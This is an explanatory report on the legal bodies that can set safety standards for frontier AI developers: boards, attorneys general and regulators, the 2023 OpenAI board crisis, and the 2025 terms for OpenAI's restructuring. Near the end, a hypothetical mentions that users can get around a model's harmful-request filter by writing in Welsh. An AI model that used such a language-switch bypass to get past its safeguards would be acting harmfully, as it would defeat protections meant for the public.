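# Who sets safety standards for frontier AI when the developer's board and its regulators disagree

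## What boards, attorneys general and regulators can require of an AI developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make these models. Before each release, managers at the developer must decide how much testing is enough and which safeguards the model needs. Directors can overrule them, a state attorney general can challenge the decision in court, and a regulator may have a statute that applies to it. These bodies answer to different people and often want different things. Much of the law comes from Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, and California, where many AI developers have their offices.

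A safety standard is a rule about what a developer must test, prevent or put in place before it trains, uses or releases a model. Developers write many of these rules themselves, in policies called safety frameworks. In an invented example, a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a known pathogen (the capability threshold). The developer asks forty graduates to plan the work on paper for two weeks, half with the model and half with only a search engine, and expert graders compare the plans (the test). If the model makes a clear difference, the developer may release it only behind a filter that stops 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests (the safeguard). The head of safety reports the results, the chief executive decides whether to release the model, and a board committee can block the release (the release decision).

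Suppose the model crosses the threshold, the filter stops only 97%, and a competitor launches next week. Who can hold the company to the 99% standard, or impose a stricter one?

### Boards of directors

A developer's board can set a safety standard if it wants to. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board determines how the company chooses its officers, unless the bylaws already do, and it can delegate nearly all its powers to a committee. So the directors in the example could hold the release until the filter reaches 99%, or require a higher rate if they thought 99% too lax. They could dismiss a chief executive who released the model anyway.

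A board can lawfully remove a chief executive even when the dispute turns hostile. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes how the board of the supermarket chain Market Basket removed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, after an investigation found that he had refused to comply with board directives and had probably supported plans for a walkout. In a publicity campaign, his spokesperson posted directors' personal contact details, and threats followed. Demoulas argued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, that the directors had acted inequitably, but the court confirmed the board's authority to remove him.

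Directors have to keep their seats, though, and by default the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, with or without cause. A company's charter can change this by giving one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, or by moving some of the board's powers to somebody else. AI companies have used their charters to let a foundation or a trust choose directors.

The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, however, Delaware judges defer to decisions that directors make carefully and loyally. If the board is content with 97%, a judge applying the rule would not ask whether that was good enough.

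The main exception for safety comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a lethal listeria outbreak. The stockholders alleged that the board had no reasonable way of monitoring food safety, a "mission critical" matter for the company. Even so, Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of a *Caremark* claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

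The Boeing cases show how difficult it is to hold directors liable for safety failures. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued the directors and won a settlement that paid the company $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024, a door plug blew off another Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Stockholders sued again, but the judge dismissed the case (Zurn 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Liability requires bad faith, which is worse than gross negligence. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Reports to the directors showed that one kind of record-keeping violation continued at a steady rate from 2021 to 2023, but management was working on it, and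 the judge held that directors who try to oversee a risk have met their duty even if the effort fails.

Zurn also separated business risk from legal risk. Directors get deference on business questions, such as how fast to build aircraft with an inexperienced workforce, but not for knowingly breaking the law. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues compare the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The bank's board had allegedly let an illegal practice continue for another year and a half while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue, and the court allowed an inference of bad faith.

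If the 99% filter is only a company policy, shipping at 97% looks like a business risk. If a statute requires the company to follow its own policy, as California's SB 53 does for large frontier developers, shipping at 97% may be a violation, and a board that knowingly approves it for revenue starts to resemble the board at Regions Bank. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* develops this argument for companies whose AI systems modify themselves, and suggests that the safety of such systems could plausibly count as "mission critical", though no court has yet agreed. After *Boeing*, a developer with a safety committee and regular reports would probably win an early dismissal unless the record showed directors choosing to break a rule.

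Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. They must first show that the directors could not judge the claim impartially, and the Boeing case did not go beyond that stage. According to Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, the $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers that went to trial in July 2025 was perhaps the first *Caremark* case involving a public company director to do so.

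### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company may serve outsiders' interests only as far as that benefits stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance three things, without specifying how much weight each should get: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter.

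It also gives those affected people no way to enforce the balance, since directors owe them no duty merely because they are affected. Only stockholders can sue over it, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. Once a company lists on a national exchange, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so far more stockholders could sue. The company must also give stockholders a statement on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require that.

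The first Delaware ruling on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) came only on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. It borrowed from two existing lenders on terms that let them convert the debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its 2021 funding round. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing mainly that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

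In an ordinary company, the *Revlon* rule requires directors who are selling control to seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule cannot govern directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), who have a statutory duty to balance competing interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). It then applied the statute's safe harbour, under which a director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs lost, having challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the students or the mission.

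In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility. Directors who hold the model back at 97% and lose a quarter's revenue are probably safe, as are directors who release it, provided that they read the test results, have no conflict of interest and break no law. A scholar of nonprofit accountability writes in The Conversation that OpenAI's board likewise decides how to weigh competing interests. California and Delaware narrowed that discretion in their 2025 terms for OpenAI's restructuring, which require directors to put the mission ahead of money on safety questions.

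### Attorneys general

An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief law officer. An AG's oldest power over an AI developer is the supervision of charities, which goes back to the English Crown's duty to defend subjects who could not defend themselves. A charity usually has no identifiable beneficiary who could sue when its directors misuse its assets, so the AG sues for the public. According to an excerpt from a draft restatement of charity law in The ALI Adviser, an AG can investigate, subpoena documents and call witnesses, but cannot make discretionary decisions for the directors and must persuade a judge to compel anything.

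The remedies listed in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101* include actions against directors who breach their duties, dissolution of the nonprofit, and settlements with periodic reporting or monitoring. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. (The section's term "public benefit corporation" means a kind of nonprofit, not Delaware's for-profit PBC.) *Corporations Code section 5142* also allows suits by the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with a property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises. According to Justia's summary of *Turner v. Victoria*, the California Supreme Court held that a director who loses their seat can continue a suit they have already brought, so a board cannot end the suit by removing the director.

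Attorneys general have the most leverage when a charity wants to make a major change, such as moving its assets into a for-profit company. Investors dislike closing a deal under the threat of a lawsuit, so an attorney general can bargain for terms that a judge might never have ordered. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. Attorneys general have this leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity, but not over Meta.

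Consumer protection law applies to every company that sells to the public. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. An AG who sues under it can ask a court to order the company to stop the practice and return customers' money, and to impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up quickly when a product has millions of users. Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can also sue under the statute. If the developer in the example advertised a 99% filter and shipped a 97% one, the AG has a straightforward deception case. If it advertised nothing, the AG must argue that the release was unfair or broke some other law.

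Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a community, even if the defendant sold nothing and made no false statement. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay for the clean-up. Courts have not settled how far the law extends to products. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove paint from old houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

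Consumer and nuisance suits usually come after a model's release, and often after somebody has been harmed, so they seldom stop that model in time. They can, however, change what the company does with its next one.

### Regulators

A regulator can act before harm occurs if a legislature has given it the power. Usually, a statute names a problem and an agency, the agency drafts detailed rules and takes public comments, and it then enforces the final rules with orders and fines. The agency cannot go further than the statute allows. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some.

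Boeing is again a good example, because its regulator moved much faster than its stockholders. Within hours of the door plug blowout, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft. Nineteen days later it effectively capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. After an audit, the FAA alleged 97 instances of noncompliance and gave Boeing 90 days to submit a plan for correcting them. The cap was to stay until the agency was satisfied. The stockholders' suit over the same incident ended two and a half years after the blowout, and they won nothing.

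No American agency has a power over frontier models equivalent to grounding an aircraft. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but the developer still writes the framework and sets the risk thresholds in it. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models.

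### When two sets of law apply

A developer in California with a Delaware charter and customers everywhere is subject to the laws of several governments. When federal and state laws conflict, the federal law displaces the state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied. It is express when Congress explicitly forbids states to regulate something. It is implied when a court infers it because federal law occupies the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law frustrates a federal goal even though a company could obey both. Duke University (2022) calls the last kind obstacle preemption, and it leaves the most room for argument. For example, if a state required outside testing before any release and Congress had passed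 a law to speed up releases, a developer could comply with both and still ask a court to strike down the state rule. Congress can prevent such claims with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive.

A president can preempt state law by executive order only with valid authority from a statute or the president's own constitutional powers, not merely by announcing a policy.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that chartered a company governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever its offices are. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the doctrine prevailed over a California statute that applies parts of California corporate law to some companies chartered elsewhere. According to a column on the legal site JD Supra, the statute covers companies that do most of their business in California and have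 more than half of their voting stock held by Californians. Another JD Supra column expresses doubt that California's courts will follow the Delaware ruling.

The internal affairs doctrine covers only a corporation's internal governance. It may prevent California from deciding to whom the directors of a Delaware corporation owe loyalty. California can still set requirements that the corporation must meet before it offers a model to Californians, and it keeps its authority over charitable assets held in the state.

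### Three kinds of disagreement

Sometimes an authority wants a higher standard of safety than the board does, for example 99% when the directors would release the model at 97%. To enforce its standard, the authority needs a legal basis, such as a statute, a false promise to customers or authority over a charity's assets. Without one, it can only ask the company to meet the standard. Delay favours the company, which can release the model while the authority's lawyers are still drafting.

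A board sometimes wants stricter safety standards than the authorities do. Safety laws generally set minimums, and the business judgment rule protects directors who exceed them, so stockholder lawsuits are seldom much of a threat to a cautious board. Market pressure is a greater threat, as is pressure from a government that is a large customer and wants fewer restrictions on what it buys.

Sometimes two authorities disagree, as when a state demands a test that the federal government thinks would slow the industry. The company can then side with whichever it prefers. Until a court or Congress decides, it may not be clear which standard is legally binding.

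To understand any of these disputes, it helps to ask who wanted the stricter standard, what each side could lawfully do regardless of what it threatened, who stood to lose money and how soon, and which standard finally applied to the model people used.

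## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were due to leave. No court had overruled the board, no shareholder could vote its members out, and no regulator had authority over who ran an AI company.

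### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019, needing far more money than donors would give, it set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the whole organisation. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) describes the terms. Investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to a hundred times their investment, and OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". If OpenAI ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, the licences to it would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity, not the investors. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

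Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it had a lot of money at stake and ran the servers on which OpenAI trained its models. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing by Elon Musk's lawyers that gives the terms of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Microsoft could earn up to six times that sum, and the cap rose by 20% a year. It would receive 49% of OpenAI's profits, and the nonprofit 2%, until outside investors had collected returns valued at $261 billion. OpenAI replaced this structure in 2025.

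### From Thursday to Tuesday

The board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025. Removing him had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would find a way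 to make them disappear. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The public learned of it on Friday, when the board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it had lost confidence in him (O'Brien, 2023). It gave no examples. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, quit the same day. Three others also left, including the director of research (SiliconANGLE, 2023, *AI coup*).

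On Saturday or Sunday, the directors spoke to the leaders of Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". In a statement quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner disputes this and says she did not arrange the call. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not identify.

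On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. Murati was by then working to reverse it, and she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a compromise, and that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it would not work. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati told Altman that things were going very badly for him and that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night. They appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

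Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. On Monday the staff began signing a letter threatening to accept the offer. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. By Field's count, more than 750 employees signed within days. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, puts the total workforce at about 770.

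Many employees had money at stake that week because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, according to the Harvard article, investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering marking the company's equity down to zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The following March, the board added three more directors and gave Altman back his seat. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that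 she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

### Was safety the reason?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, and that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

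OpenAI never published the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers separated questions of trust from questions of safety. McCauley had doubts about Taylor, who oversaw the review with Summers. She testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board and that, as she recalled, Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

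Toner's public account has been harsher than the review's. Within weeks of the dismissal, she said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her into resigning (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). In a 2024 podcast, excerpted in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

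Far more came out through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk, an early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and which went to trial in 2026. In her deposition, McCauley agreed with a questioner that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner testified that the candidates he proposed instead mostly came from commercial startups.
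- He told the board that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
- He did not disclose a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint board's review.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
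- He said that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review, and this was untrue.

Four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise, which is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that safety was not the reason, but none of them is a complaint that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The directors wanted to know whether OpenAI was following its own review process, rather than to set a stricter standard, and they had stopped believing what Altman told them about it. At trial, Toner described the cause in similar terms, as a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

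The evidence for the individual incidents varies in quality and is strongest for the claim about GPT-4 Turbo. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said under oath that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever included the episode in his memo on Murati's word. He never spoke to the lawyer, and he conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through review. Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

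David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side hired, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. If those facts were true, the directors had good grounds to dismiss the chief executive solely because they no longer trusted him.

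### Why the directors lost

Legal scholars describe what they think happened as amoral drift, a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for companies with many small shareholders. If a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profit by polluting more, each shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and choose the dirtier strategy first. The obvious remedy is to take power away from shareholders, which OpenAI had already done about as thoroughly as possible.

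The Harvard article argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. A startup cannot pay scarce researchers and enormous computing bills entirely in cash, so it pays partly in equity. This creates what the article calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who want profit as much as shareholders do and can also stop the work. Altman told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the work would be effectively paralysed. Within weeks of the dismissal, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita had similarly written that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of executives as well as investors, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) blames the design itself, which raises money from people who want profit and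 then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up.

The rival explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly, and plenty of evidence supports this. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". The employees also attacked the process in their letter, and Murati testified that the way the board handled the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. The directors of Market Basket, by contrast, investigated their chief executive before they removed him, and their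 decision stood.

Murati was partly responsible for the failure to communicate. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Murati wanted the board to legitimise its decision before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realise that her own support would have legitimised the decision.

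Bad preparation probably explains why nearly the whole staff turned on the directors, but not why that was enough to defeat them. According to Sutskever, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. Directors who are willing to lose the company are hard to threaten with its collapse, as long as the collapse would stop the work. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant that the same people would have built the same models there, with no nonprofit board above them. Campbell testified that this prospect was why she signed the letter, since she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety.

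The scholars' claim that profit drove the revolt is weaker. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he was not worried about losing them, and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Nobody knows how many of the other signatories were thinking of their shares. The Harvard article acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened and that the board may have misjudged its staff.

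The dismissal might have held if the directors had first finished an inquiry and secured Murati's public support. That might have split the staff, leaving Microsoft fewer people to hire. But an open inquiry would also have given Altman weeks to organise against the directors, which Sutskever feared.

The Harvard article considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals, but raises two problems. First, somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted is a poor choice for the job. Second, such shares usually pay out after three years, while some of the dangers may take decades to appear. The article concludes that if citizens think AI is a serious threat, they should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

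## The terms California and Delaware set for OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to take its business out of its nonprofit's control. Before the restructuring closed in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to make OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control and add a rule about safety to the company's charter.

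### Why OpenAI needed two states not to object

OpenAI's nonprofit held its stake in the business for the charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

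Formally, OpenAI wanted each attorney general to promise not to object to the restructuring, although news reports often described the states' approval as a legal requirement. Critics cited California's interventions in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that those cases relied on a statute about health facilities. But either attorney general could still have asked a judge to block the deal, and OpenAI could not risk a long court case.

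The Fletcher School at Tufts University reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business without profit caps. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank followed in March 2025. According to Fortune, OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full amount. OpenAI told Bonta that many other investors had declined to invest because the old structure did not offer ordinary equity. If an attorney general had taken another six months over the review, the delay could have cost the company billions of dollars.

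### The first plan and the retreat

Under the December 2024 plan, the for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run all of OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general would still have supervised the nonprofit, but it would no longer have controlled the company that built the models.

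Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October 2024, when news of the plan came out, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit.

Two groups petitioned the attorneys general in April 2025 with different demands. The first was a coalition of more than 50 Californian organisations, concerned mainly with OpenAI's charitable assets. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* estimated that these were worth up to $300 billion. The coalition asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to halt the conversion, have the assets properly valued and distribute them to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

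The second group thought control mattered more than money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that no payment could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of one of the world's leading AI companies. The nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general could enforce it. In a PBC, only stockholders could sue, and they would usually have a financial reason to put profit first. The letter also cited Delaware case law under which a charity's directors cannot do anything that clearly threatens its purpose, even if they have no personal interest in the decision. If that was right, the business judgment rule would not have protected the board's decision to give up control.

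On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussions with both states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI also credited talks with civic leaders, who, unlike the states, could not have held up the deal.

A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that the nonprofit's control of the board was not enough. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for releasing a dangerous model to make money, their successors would have the same legal duty to weigh stockholders' interests and might make the same decision. The group therefore asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the company's charter that put the mission above every other interest.

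OpenAI responded to the coalition's petition in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. It argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity in the business, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for other assets at an independently assessed price. Because the nonprofit still held this equity, OpenAI argued, nobody had diverted those assets to private use. OpenAI also argued that it needed money for its mission. GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and Google was planning to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025. OpenAI argued that if it could not compete, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI.

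In the letter, OpenAI did not contest Bonta's authority. The petitioners had argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not prevent California from acting against a Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI declined to debate the point while it was cooperating with both states. According to the letter, OpenAI had by then offered to let the nonprofit appoint and remove the company's directors and veto a sale or a change of mission. Those directors would still balance the mission against stockholders' interests, as in any other PBC, and would have no special duty on safety questions.

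On 5 September, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They wrote that whatever safeguards OpenAI had were not working, asked for information about its safety precautions, and linked the issue to their review of the restructuring. OpenAI accepted the special duty on safety at some point between May and October. It is not publicly known whether the deaths changed its position or whether the states had already been asking for the clause.

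### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) dated 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same terms the next day. The paragraph numbers below refer to the California memorandum.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. This stock gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them (paragraph 2). The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that carry the right to vote on directors (paragraph 7).

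Under paragraph 8, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the hypothetical case of the 97% filter, directors may ask whether releasing the model would be good for humanity, but they may not weigh the quarter's revenue against the danger. On other questions, such as subscription prices, they balance interests in the usual way. Not For Private Gain had asked for the mission to come first on every question.

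Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, remains a committee of the foundation's board. The company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, consistent with how the committee worked before the restructuring, and must promptly send the contract to the attorney general.

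The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's board (paragraph 10). The first chair under these terms is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the safety information the company's directors receive.

Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model passes every threshold in OpenAI's policy. Even with the filter in the example at 99%, the committee could hold the model back if testers had found another problem. The foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

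The company must give the foundation, without charge, the staff, research and models the foundation reasonably needs (paragraph 13). If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one foundation director besides the committee's chair must have no seat on the company's board (paragraph 14).

Several terms are meant to keep the attorney general and the public informed. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission (paragraph 17). Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (paragraph 18).

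The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes (paragraph 19):

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- an amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the foundation's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts (paragraph 20). Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24), and neither side can end the agreement alone (paragraph 27).

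Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that Delaware's terms omit the promise to keep both headquarters in California and the duty to give notice of a move. The states also describe the additional foundation-only director differently. California's text refers to a "current" foundation director, which might mean an existing director has to leave the company's board. Jennings's summary requires only that two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off that board, so OpenAI could comply by recruiting somebody new.

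California had an economic interest in the outcome as well as a legal one. Six of the memorandum's nine opening recitals are about OpenAI's ties to the state, including the jobs and tax revenue the company expects to generate there. These recitals suggest that Bonta had reasons to avoid a fight that might drive OpenAI away, though they don't affect the safety terms.

### If the committee wants to stop a release

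Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested delays twice and met no pushback, so the following dispute is hypothetical. In this example, OpenAI's policy requires a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests, and the new model's filter stops 99.2%. The committee then learns that users can often get around the filter by writing in Welsh. It wants three more weeks of work, but a competitor launches next week and OpenAI's board wants to go ahead.

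If the committee orders a halt, the board cannot object that the model met the 99% threshold, because paragraph 11 allows a halt even then. The board also cannot object that the delay will cost $200 million, because paragraph 8 excludes stockholders' financial interests from the decision.

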